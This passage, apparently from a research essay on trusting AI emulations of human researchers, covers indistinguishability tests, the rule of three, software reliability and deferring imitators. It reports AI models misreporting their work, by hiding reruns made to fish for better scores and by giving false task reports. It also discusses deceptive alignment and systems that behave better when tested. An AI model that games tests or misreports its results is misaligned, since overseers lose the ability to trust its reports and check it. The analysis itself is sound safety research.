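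The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have been unsympathetic to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the papers unambiguously poor. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures. The agents were not copies of the reviewers, so the study does not measure how well an emulation would do. It does show that an original who has spent months answering a question can judge someone else's attempt in detail, but nobody has that advantage on a question that is still open.

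### Problems the original could only check

When the job is to find a prompt that makes a model lie, the original researcher would probably report trying a few dozen prompts without success. A useful emulation would differ by supplying one that works. The original could easily guess that the emulation had produced it, but this does not matter to the laboratory, which can run the prompt and see the lie. That test establishes correctness directly, as a proof checker does for a mathematical proof, so fidelity to the original adds very little.

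This works only if somebody carries out the check. An experiment with research ideas suggests that reading a research plan can give quite different results from checking it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language models. A language model had generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Si, Hashimoto and Yang assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper on the results.

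In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated the ideas before anyone tried them. Another 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects. Neither group knew whether an idea came from a person or a model. The scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
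| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure before people tried them, but their scores fell significantly more afterward. They ended up scoring slightly lower than the human ideas, although that final difference is not significant when each project counts once.

Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and gave it credit for the paper that would result. Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that they had almost entirely overlooked at first. For most measures, an idea's score before the experiments only weakly predicted its score afterwards.

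The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas a current model would produce. But the reviewers were human experts, and there is no reason to think that human experts have become much better at predicting from a description whether a method will work. The original faces the same difficulty when an emulation proposes an experiment. If they label the proposal "mine" and find no fault in it, they have made the same kind of judgement as the first reviewers, and checking the proposal would still take the 103 hours of work.

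Judges can also tell whether a human or an AI wrote a plan while rating both groups' plans about equally. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, collected one-page plans for eight research projects. Human researchers wrote eight of the plans, and language models from 2025 wrote 24. Four physicists judged them blind. They correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, an advantage of about 0.26 over chance if both kinds of plan count equally. Yet their average ratings for the two groups were 3.51 and 3.52 out of 5. An emulation of a researcher could therefore clearly fail an indistinguishability test and still produce plans that experts rate as highly as the researcher's own.

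Two newer AI models, given the same anonymous plans, correctly identified the source of all 32. They also rated the AI plans about one point higher than the human ones. Liu and colleagues treat this difference as a bias in favour of AI writing. The human reviewers might instead have missed something good about the AI plans. The ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the study compared the plans without carrying them out.

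Even after an experiment, a reader may learn less from the report than from the records behind it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% on a more generous measure that ignores its slowness. Fable's method achieved none of that improvement.

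The models' write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, which is the same statistical fault as reporting the best of 20 comparisons. Fable described its reruns in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented old methods as new. The Epoch researchers knew that AI models had written the reports, so their reading was not blind, but the performance figures were measured and do not depend on a reader's opinion. An original who saw only the write-ups and was careless about repeated comparisons might have accepted both.

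Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting of this kind in their agents' papers, so it is not inevitable. Newer models may do better in other ways too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models' AI research abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

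### Problems the original can neither solve nor check

When the emulation predicts whether a training method will still work on a much more capable model, the original can only compare that prediction with their own guesses. If they cannot tell the two apart, this shows only that they cannot rule the prediction out. They would be equally unable to rule out many others, including ones that contradict it.

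Suppose the laboratory starts with a 30% probability that a long argument for the training method is sound. The original reads it, finds nothing wrong and says that it could be their own work. If they would react this way to 80% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones, their reaction is no evidence at all, and the probability stays at 30%. If they could tell the difference a little, and would accept only 40% of the unsound ones, it would rise to:

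(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 46%

The laboratory needs to know these acceptance rates, and it cannot measure them on problems whose answers nobody knows.

Bowkis and colleagues expect that making highly capable AI safe may require arguments of this sort. An AI might reason with concepts that people don't have, or rely on patterns it has picked up from far more data than a person could read. People would then be unable to follow the argument or find an error in it. They also suggest studying the problem now with tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot.

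An organiser could adapt this by emulating a first-year student, who then acts as the original. The student labels answers to problems beyond their ability, and a professor marks the same answers for correctness. If the student accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, this suggests that the professor might do the same when acting as the original on harder problems. The comparison is only approximate, since a professor may be better than a student at recognising when a problem is beyond them.

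In practice, it is important that the original can tell which problems they are able to check. They may believe they have checked an argument when they have only followed its steps one by one and missed an assumption. Planting faults in arguments and measuring how many the original catches can expose this for problems that other people understand.

### Answers better than the original's

A faithful copy fails where the original fails. If the system gives an answer that the original could not have given, that answer must have come at least partly from something else, most likely the underlying language model. The system's resemblance to the original is then no reason to trust the answer.

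An indistinguishability test penalises correct answers to problems that the original cannot solve. Suppose that 40 of the 400 answers in the invented test concern such problems, 20 from each source. The original wrote "I don't know" 20 times, and the emulation solved all 20 of its problems. The original would easily label these 40 answers correctly and, if the other 360 were perfectly matched, would get about half of them right by guessing. Its total would be about 220, which pure guessing would reach less than 3% of the time. The emulation would probably fail because it solved problems that the original could not, and to pass it would have to write "I don't know" as well.

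If an emulated researcher passes the test and later solves a problem that the original could not, the laboratory learns that the system does not always behave as it did in the test. This may be welcome. If the solution is a prompt that makes a model lie, the laboratory can run it to check that it works, then use it regardless of what produced it. But if the solution is an argument that nobody can check, the laboratory is relying on an AI system of unknown reliability that writes like a trusted colleague, and the familiar style may make people less careful.

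Some of an emulation's improvements on the original still draw only on the original's abilities. An emulation that has the original's knowledge but never misreads a column of figures is doing what the original does when they make no mistakes. An emulation that works on a problem for ten years may reach a solution that the original would also have reached in that time. Before crediting the original with a surprising answer, the laboratory could ask them to follow the emulation's reasoning and say whether they might have taken each step. A step that depends on a theorem from a field the original has never studied did not come from the original.

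### Abilities that a test does not show

The underlying system may have such extra abilities even if no test answer reveals them, as Yudkowsky's example of the Go master suggested. In his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he extends the argument to language models, which developers first train to predict text.

Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a person can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes after seeing the product, a system would have to factor it, which for large enough numbers is beyond any known method for ordinary computers. A person may also spend days on a paragraph that a model has to predict one word at a time, with a limited amount of calculation for each word.

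The same applies to mistakes. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors they will make. She can play the part convincingly without being as error-prone herself. An emulation that repeats the original's mistake about statistics might therefore have the information needed for the right answer but give the wrong one because the original would. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how people might use such predictors safely, makes a similar point about ability in general. If nobody alive could perform a task, a model that predicts present-day people will not perform it either, even if it is able to.

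Yudkowsky concluded that predicting human text is a harder task than being a human. Several commenters accepted that training on prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but objected to the comparison. A task can have no upper limit on difficulty even if no particular system gets very far with it. One commenter also pointed out that developers now use many other kinds of training, so conclusions about a pure predictor may not apply to current models.

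Passing the test also falls short of exact imitation, since producing 200 short answers that satisfy one tired judge takes much less ability than matching a person in every respect. In the Dennett experiment, a model based on GPT-3 misled the experts about half the time, but nobody would claim that GPT-3 was a better philosopher than Dennett. A pass therefore does not prove that the system has hidden abilities. Its builders can often tell whether it does from the underlying model, since an emulation based on a strong research model probably keeps that model's abilities.

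A system can also be more capable than the original in some ways and less capable in others, and imitation works badly for such a system. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them.

If the robot always stacks the blocks slowly, it never does anything that the person does, so the total variation distance is 1 and a good judge is right every time. If it always knocks them over, as the person does 5% of the time, the distance falls to 0.95 and the best judge is right 97.5% of the time. The robot is therefore hardest to distinguish from the person when it always fails, even though anyone would prefer that it stack the blocks slowly.

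Suppose an emulated researcher can prove certain results only by working through hundreds of cases, while the original proves them with short, elegant arguments. The emulation's proofs would be correct but easy to tell apart from the original's. If its builders trained it to be indistinguishable, it might learn to give up on those problems, as the original occasionally does. Christiano concludes that training a system to imitate people does not guarantee that it will do only what they would do, and that people should not always want this guarantee.

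### More time and more copies

An emulation might not need any ability that the original lacks, because copies can work for longer and in greater numbers. In *Training AI to do alignment research*, Clymer (2025) uses this point to answer the worry that people who don't know how to do a piece of research will only be able to train an AI to repeat their own bad ideas. Clymer calls this worry "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributes it to Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

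Clymer proposes that developers choose some of the most reasonable people from every school of thought, train agents to predict their actions, and let the agents do research and debate for a long time. If the agents are faithful, trusting them should be no worse than trusting those people. Christiano argues similarly in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He accepts that his method cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but expects that people given that time would eventually reach good enough answers.

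Running many copies helps most when the original has a small chance of success and anyone can recognise a success. If the original has a 1% chance of finding the lying prompt in a year, and 300 copies search independently for a year, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. There is no gain if the original would never think of the right kind of prompt, because the copies wouldn't either.

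Running many copies also doesn't help much if nobody can recognise a correct answer. Suppose 300 copies work on the question about the training method. Three reach the right answer, and 30 reach wrong answers that look equally convincing to the original. If the laboratory picks one of these 33 answers at random, it has a 9% chance of being right, and it may do worse by following the majority.

More time is harder to assess because it can change what a person can check as well as what they can solve. A copy that studied a new branch of mathematics for ten years might be able to judge arguments that the living original cannot follow. The original would then have no way to tell whether the copy had made progress or elaborate errors.

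Yudkowsky's objection concerns this last possibility. He imagines a program that plays Go slightly better when it runs for longer. Someone might train a second program to produce immediately what the first would produce after a long run, then repeat the process. But unless something outside the program records who wins, repeating this can only move it towards the conclusions it would have reached anyway, which may not be good. By the same reasoning, thinking for longer helps people only if they can already get very far by thinking. Yudkowsky does believe that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano "could do nice things".

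Yudkowsky is much more doubtful about copies that each work for a single day. His test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. A bright person who knows only arithmetic might learn algebra in a day, but not calculus. He does not see how any number of such people, passing notes from one day to the next, could invent the method and understand it. Christiano disagrees, and suggests running experiments on simpler tasks to see how far people can divide up a problem in this way.

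One reader of Clymer's essay argued that most groups that set out to solve the alignment problem would eventually drift into doing something else, so a faithful simulation of such a group would probably do so too. Clymer guesses that humanity would succeed if it had a really long time. They disagree about what people can achieve, and evidence that a copy is faithful cannot resolve that.

### Work that the original has not written yet

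A language model will have difficulty writing a useful paper that the original will publish in five years if it skips the years of thought behind it. Such a paper must contain something the original has not yet worked out, which is therefore missing from their existing writing. The model can easily predict a paper that only repeats the original's earlier ideas, but that paper would not be useful.

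As the request moves further from what the original has written, the model may stop predicting the original at all. One reason, discussed earlier, is that the future may contain AI systems writing under human names. Another is that a very impressive result is itself surprising. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a million to the original solving a famous problem next year, and one in 10,000 to a convincing solution appearing under the original's name that someone or something else wrote, perhaps an AI system or a hoaxer. If a user then asks the model to continue a text that begins as a convincing solution by the original, the probability that the original is its author is:

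0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

The most accurate continuation therefore probably imitates the hoaxer or the AI. For a routine paper, which the original might have a 50% chance of writing, the same calculation gives a probability of well over 99% that the original is the author. Asking for a better answer makes the model less likely to still be predicting the person the laboratory trusts.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes simple trials with GPT-3.5 in which the framing of a request changed the response. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. It had predicted a document that claims to solve the problem, which is much easier than solving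 it.

The model also did not seem to be predicting the future when asked to. It tended to write from the point of view of someone in the present, and a related model often judged a newspaper article inauthentic if it was dated after 2022, even when it accepted the same article with an earlier date. These models are several generations old. The analysis suggests that developers could make later ones better at predicting the future by training them on texts in date order, or by labelling every text with its date and source. Better prediction would also bring back the risk that the model predicts an AI author.

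A safer approach is to ask for work only slightly ahead of the original's own. The emulation could write what the original might produce in the next month, the original could correct it, and the next request could start from the corrected version. This limits how far the emulation can stray from the original, but progress depends on how quickly the original can understand and correct each step.

An organiser can use the past to estimate roughly how large a step is reasonable. They can train the emulation only on what the original wrote before 2023, ask it for the original's views on questions that came up in each later year, and compare its answers with what the original wrote. If the answers match well for one year but after three years are no better than those of a model given no information about the original, the laboratory would have little reason to treat a prediction of the original's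 work in 2031 as the original's.

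## From sampled items to untested high-stakes ones

Some questions a laboratory wants answered are well within the original's ability, but one wrong answer could do serious or irreversible harm. These are high-stakes items. For example, if the emulation wrongly says that a new AI system is safe to release, the laboratory may be unable to undo the damage. A test with 400 answers will contain few high-stakes items or none, so the laboratory has to estimate how the emulation will behave on them from its answers to ordinary questions.

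Extending the test result to untested questions is easiest if they resemble the tested ones, as they would if the organiser had drawn the test questions at random from everything the laboratory was going to ask.

### A small difference and a rare blunder

Since d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and the emulation give to any event, it limits how often the emulation can blunder:

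P(emulation blunders) ≤ P(original blunders) + d

This limit is useful for common events but poor for rare ones. If the original recommends repeating an experiment 30% of the time and d is 0.01, the emulation does so between 29% and 31% of the time. But if the original would approve a disastrous plan once in 100,000 questions, an emulation with the same d could approve one about once in 100. A laboratory that asked the original 1,000 such questions a year would expect one disaster a century. With the emulation, it might get ten a year.

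The limit is weak because it adds d to the original's rate. A d of 0.01 might consist of many harmless differences in wording or entirely of disasters. In the invented test, d could be 0.10 even if the original were the best possible judge, so the formula alone would allow a disaster in one answer in ten. To lower the limit on d to one in 100,000, the original would have to judge about 38 billion answers and still score 50%.

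A guarantee that limited the emulation's rate of giving any response to a multiple of the original's rate would be much more useful. If the original blunders once in 100,000 questions and the multiple is two, the emulation would blunder at most twice in 100,000. A pass can't support such a guarantee, because the judge will probably never see a blunder from either source. An emulation that blundered once in 1,000 answers, 100 times as often as the original, would still have an 82% chance of giving 200 answers without a blunder.

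### Counting clean answers

The laboratory can get a better limit by counting serious faults directly. If each answer has a probability p of containing one, the chance that n answers contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives a clean run at least 5% of the time is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. It works well when n is above 30.

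The original flagged no serious faults in the emulation's 200 answers. If the original notices every fault, the emulation's fault rate could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%. But the original probably doesn't notice every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises people who combine the results of medical studies to check how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they draw any conclusion from a count of zero. If the original flags only 30% of faults (its catch rate), the 1.5% limit applies to flagged faults, and the limit on all faults is 1.5% divided by 0.3, or 5%. In general, for n answers and a catch rate of c, the limit is 3/(cn).

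The number of clean answers needed rises quickly as the acceptable fault rate falls.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean answers needed if the original notices everything | Clean answers needed at a 30% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |

An original who spent five minutes on each answer and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 12 years to read 300,000 answers. One flagged fault would raise the number of answers required to about 474,000. If the builders then retrained the emulation to remove the fault, the old system's answers might no longer be a reliable guide to the new system.

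### Why engineers cannot test their way to very reliable software

Aircraft engineers met the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years to see a single failure.

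Repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli did find an exception. If a system receives only one input a month, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. An emulation that advises on one release a month is a little like this, since a language model can answer years' worth of such questions in an afternoon. But they also point out that checking an output often takes much longer than producing it. A person might need days to check whether a recommendation to release a system was right.

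Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that someone who starts with no idea how reliable a program is, then sees it run for some time without failing, should give it an even chance of running that long again. In the invented test, assuming the original notices every fault, 200 clean answers would give an even chance that the next 200 will all be clean. The laboratory could be 95% confident only that the next ten will all be clean.

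Someone who starts with a strong belief in the program can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of that conclusion comes from the initial belief. In one of the paper's examples, an observer wants to believe that a program will probably run for a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. To reach that conclusion after the test, the observer has to believe it almost from the start.

Nobody has tested the original on 300,000 questions either. People trust the original partly because they know a great deal about human beings, and expect a careful researcher who understands that a plan would be disastrous to refuse it. A laboratory has no comparable experience of emulations. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts from ignorance and has seen a method succeed n times out of n should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a builder had made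 five emulations and all had proved reliable, the probability that the sixth is reliable would be 6/7 (about 86%), provided that it resembles the others in every way that matters.

Testing has since become much easier, because engineers can run huge numbers of cases on simulators. Reviewing their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that doubts now centre on other issues, such as whether the test oracle is trustworthy. An oracle is whatever decides if an output is correct. In the test of an emulation, the oracle is the original. A laboratory could have AI systems check a million answers in the original's place, but it would need to know how often those systems catch each kind of fault.

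They also reject the idea, which some readers had attributed to them, that nobody can establish a failure rate below a fixed number such as one in 100,000. The lowest rate that testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available about it. When the evidence falls short, they would rather society decided openly whether to accept the risk than have engineers claim more than their tests can show.

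### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times in fresh conversations, which is impractical with a person. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict behaviour that has not yet appeared. For each question, they estimate the probability, however small, that an answer shows some unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions.

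They found that the growth is fairly regular. If p is the probability for the worst question in a set, −log p tends to shrink by the same factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. Suppose the emulation blunders once in 10,000 attempts on the worst of 100 questions, and once in 1,000 attempts on the worst of 1,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.25 for 10,000 questions and about −1.7 for 100,000. The emulation would then blunder about 2% of the time on the worst of 100,000 questions, although it may never have blundered in an ordinary test.

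Jones and colleagues tried this on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their settings for these behaviours, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to gain power or avoid being shut down. They tested older models, from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, but the method does not depend on a particular model.

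For a laboratory with an emulated researcher, this could replace hundreds of thousands of questions with about a thousand, but only if a program can recognise the behaviour. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one particular sentence or keyword. A program could probably tell whether the emulation, without seeing any test results, had recommended releasing a system. The program would have more trouble with a subtle statistical error, and the original could not realistically read 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 questions to look for one.

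The result is also a forecast, not a guarantee. The largest set the researchers checked was about 1,000 times the size of the smallest, and they drew the questions for both from the same source. They did not study what happens when the questions change.

### Questions unlike those in the test

The emulation may differ greatly from the original on a rare topic even if d for the whole test is very small. If a topic makes up a share w of the questions, d on that topic can be as high as the overall d divided by w. With an overall d of 0.01 and a topic that makes up 1% of the questions, d on that topic could be 1, so the emulation might never answer those questions the way the original would.

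Counting faults has the same problem. If 1% of the questions in the invented test were high-stakes items, only about two of the emulation's 200 answers would concern them. Even if the original notices every fault, finding none in two answers is compatible with a fault rate of up to 78% for these items.

An organiser can improve on this by including more high-stakes questions. With 100 such questions and no flagged faults, the limit falls to 3%, or to 10% if only 30% of faults are caught. The organiser still has to predict which topics will matter, and the most dangerous question may be about a system or accident that nobody has thought of yet.

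Pressure is harder to reproduce in a test than subject matter. The original wrote their 200 test answers knowing that nothing depended on them. In real use, the emulation may receive a question with a note that the release is in two hours, the chief executive has already announced it, and three colleagues have approved it. The organiser can add such notes to test questions and give them to both the emulation and the original. But the original knows the notes are fictional, so their answers show only how they respond to imaginary pressure.

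Engineers often deal with unfamiliar conditions by testing under worse ones. If a bridge holds twice the heaviest load it will ever carry, they can be confident about ordinary traffic. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this reasoning usually fails for software, which tends to break on unusual combinations of inputs rather than when some quantity gets too large. A program that handles difficult inputs may fail on an easy one. The same is probably true of emulations, so good answers to 100 very hard questions about safety would be weak evidence that an emulation would correctly answer an easier question with an unusual detail.

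### Errors that compound over a project

A long project differs from the test even if every step looks familiar at first. If the emulation has a 1% chance at each step of doing something the original would not have done, it has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of completing a 200-step project without deviating.

How much this matters depends on what happens after the first deviation. An emulation that immediately returned to the original's path would deviate on an average of two steps out of 200, and the project might hardly suffer. If it never recovered, an average of about 114 steps would be wrong. For example, it might choose the wrong data set at step 30 and then spend the remaining 170 steps analysing it.

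Robotics researchers know this problem from imitation learning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can grow with the square of a task's length. If a system makes the wrong choice with probability ε in the situations that an expert encounters, its expected number of mistakes over T steps is at most:

T²ε

The bound has one factor of T because the system has T chances to leave the expert's path. It has a second because the system may then get every remaining step wrong, since nobody has shown it what to do in places where the expert never goes. With 200 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 400 mistakes in 200 steps, so it gives no reassurance. Lowering it to one expected mistake would require an error rate of one in 40,000. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was that low would take 120,000 steps without an error.

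The square is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that very simple tasks can reach it, but also shows that the growth can be much slower, depending on how the system learns. Language models are usually trained to give a high probability to whatever the person did next. Foster and colleagues prove that with this method, the loss from imperfect imitation grows only in proportion to the length of the task if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the total value at stake stays fixed as tasks get longer, the loss need not grow at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, systems trained this way did about as well on long tasks as on short ones.

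An emulated researcher may not meet the conditions for these results. The system must be able to represent the expert exactly, and real researchers do not always make the same choice. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues show that growth with the square of the length is sometimes unavoidable, though the growth is milder when the expert could recover from a wrong step. Their results also assume that the system learns from records of complete tasks. Few researchers have kept a step-by-step record of even one project, and papers and short answers are not a substitute.

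Ross and Bagnell proposed training the system on its own mistakes. The expert is in control at first, and the system gradually takes over while the expert continues to show what they would do. The system therefore learns how to act in the situations it gets itself into. They used methods of this kind to train systems to play a racing game and *Mario Bros.*

A laboratory can apply the same idea after training by having the original review the project at intervals. If the original reviewed the work ten times, once every 20 steps, and corrected any deviations, even an emulation that never recovered by itself would get only about 20 of the 200 steps wrong on average. The reviews would help less if the original missed some deviations, as a catch rate of 30% suggests they might.

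### Systems that behave differently when someone is testing them

All of these estimates assume that the emulation would respond to a question the same way in a test as in real use. The dishonest applicant who passes the bank-teller test and then robs the bank violates this assumption. If an emulation also behaves differently in real use, adding more test questions will not help, because they only measure its behaviour in tests.

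The results could be very misleading if the emulation can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a test question as a test 95% of the time and always answers well when it does, but blunders on 10% of the questions it believes are real. In the invented test, it would take about ten of the 200 questions for real ones and would have a 37% chance of making no blunders. If it made none, the rule of three would put its fault rate at no more than 1.5%, when the rate in real use was 10%.

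This doesn't require a hidden plan, because people are often more careful when they know someone is checking their work. The original knew that their 200 answers were part of a test, and a faithful emulation would copy the extra care. Like the original, it might then be less careful in routine work.

The more worrying possibility is that a system has goals of its own and imitates the original only as long as this serves them. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment and made the best-known argument for it. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for imitators before answering it. During training, developers adjust a neural network to predict human actions better. One kind of network predicts well by working out what a person would do. Another contains a part that has its own goal and understands that it is in training. This part predicts well so that developers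 won't change it, and waits until they put the system to use. The two networks would behave identically during training, so the training data could not show which one the developers had made. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that the second kind might appear.

Cohen and Hutter give two main reasons for doubting that it would. First, the scheming part would need unusual beliefs. During training, it helps produce one prediction, and then the calculation ends. It never sees its output affect the outside world, so it has no reason to believe that it runs on a computer and will later be free to act. It may know a great deal about the world, because it has to predict people who live there, without knowing that its own choices could change anything in it.

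Their second reason is that training would gradually remove the scheming part. Another part of the network must work out what a human would do, and during training the schemer can only approve the result. As they put it, "a rock could do that". Training keeps adjusting the network to predict better, and the network would predict better if the schemer's share of it were used for something helpful. The schemer can't prevent this, because its only choice is whether to approve the prediction, and refusing would make the prediction worse.

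They are more cautious about the second argument than the first, because it depends on how developers design the network. If the same parts of the network did both jobs, training might take longer to remove the schemer, though they expect it eventually would. They say the argument is not conclusive. They also note that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, not imitation.

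For an emulation trained only on the original's writing, this is a reasonably strong case that deliberate deception is unlikely. The first argument is weaker for emulations built on today's chatbots. Developers tell these models that they are AI systems, train them by reinforcement learning on the results of their actions, and let them use tools that affect the outside world. An emulated alignment researcher would also have learned from many papers about how AI systems might behave in tests. Such a system would have the beliefs that Cohen and Hutter say an imitator would lack, though knowing about deception doesn't mean it would deceive anyone.

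Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether models choose their answers with a grader in mind. The unmentioned shortcuts in Google's small training run and GPT-5.5's false reports of finished tasks suggest that some models might, but the experiment with Olmo 3 found no sign of it. None of these studies compared a system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, so they give no estimate of how often the two differ.

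An organiser can reduce the problem by testing the emulation on real work. The emulation does its ordinary jobs, and the original later reviews a random sample of the results. Because the sample comes from real use, the rule of three applies to the rate that the laboratory cares about. For a high-stakes item, this review could come too late, so the laboratory would have to wait for the original's verdict before acting on the answer.

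### An imitator that asks the original

A builder could design the emulation to ask the original for help when it is unsure what the original would do, rather than deciding in advance which answers need the original's attention. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does this and proves several results about it. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the imitator could start again after a mistake. This imitator is meant for situations where that is impossible, such as when a laboratory can't take back a disastrous release.

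The imitator keeps a large collection of candidate models of the original, each of which gives a probability to every possible action. As it sees more of the original's choices, it gives more weight to the models that predicted them well. It considers every model whose weight is not too small compared with the weights of the models ranked above it, and it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the original to choose.

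Suppose two candidate models are left, and the question is what to do with a new result. The models nearly agree in the first row below but not in the second. The three numbers in each cell are the probabilities of publishing the result, repeating the experiment and dropping the project.

| | First model | Second model | Lowest probabilities | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar result | 50%, 30%, 20% | 40%, 40%, 20% | 40%, 30%, 20% | 10% |
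| Strange result | 90%, 5%, 5% | 5%, 5%, 90% | 5%, 5%, 5% | 85% |

If one of the candidates is an exact model of the original and is still among those the imitator uses, the imitator can never choose an action by itself more often than the original would. Referring some questions to the original adds a little to each action's probability, but at any single step the total is at most double the original's. A blunder the original makes once in 100,000 times would therefore happen at most twice in 100,000, which is a kind of guarantee that a small d cannot give.

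Over many steps, these small increases can multiply, so the guarantee for a whole project is weaker. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the original in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. But their upper bound on its probability under the imitator falls very slowly as its probability under the original falls. They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop asking.

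They illustrate the method with an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which would have included a client request, it requested help from the agent about 487 times on average. In 20 runs, no client left because of bad recommendations.

The most demanding of the guarantee's assumptions is that one of the candidate models matches the original exactly. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic and hope that a close approximation would be enough. The builder also has to choose the weight below which a model is ignored, which requires guessing how much weight the true model had at the start. A cautious guess keeps the true model under consideration but makes the imitator ask more often. The strongest results also assume that the world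 responds the same way to an action whether the original or the imitator chose it. That would fail if, for example, people tried to manipulate the emulation in ways they would not try with the original.

The method mostly takes up the original's time, and the proof puts no limit on the total number of questions. It limits only the expected sum, over all steps, of the cube of the imitator's probability of asking, so the imitator can keep asking forever at a falling rate. The limit is also very loose. With ten possible actions, a starting weight of 1% for the true model and a 99% chance of never discarding it, the formula gives a limit of more than 10¹⁶, so the imitator could ask at every step of a whole career without exceeding it. The travel agent's imitator asked about only 4% of the clients' requests, but a researcher's decisions are much more varied than a choice of restaurant. The original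 must also remain available for as long as the imitator is in use, so this method could not work for an emulation built to carry on a researcher's work after their death.

Nobody can run the full method on a large language model, but builders can approximate it by training several emulations of the same person and consulting the original whenever they disagree. Cohen and colleagues mention a similar experiment, in which an imitator became more robust by deferring to the person it was imitating whenever its models disagreed enough. The emulations would need to differ in useful ways, because if a builder made all of them from one language model, they might confidently agree on an answer that the original would have rejected, and nobody would consult the original.

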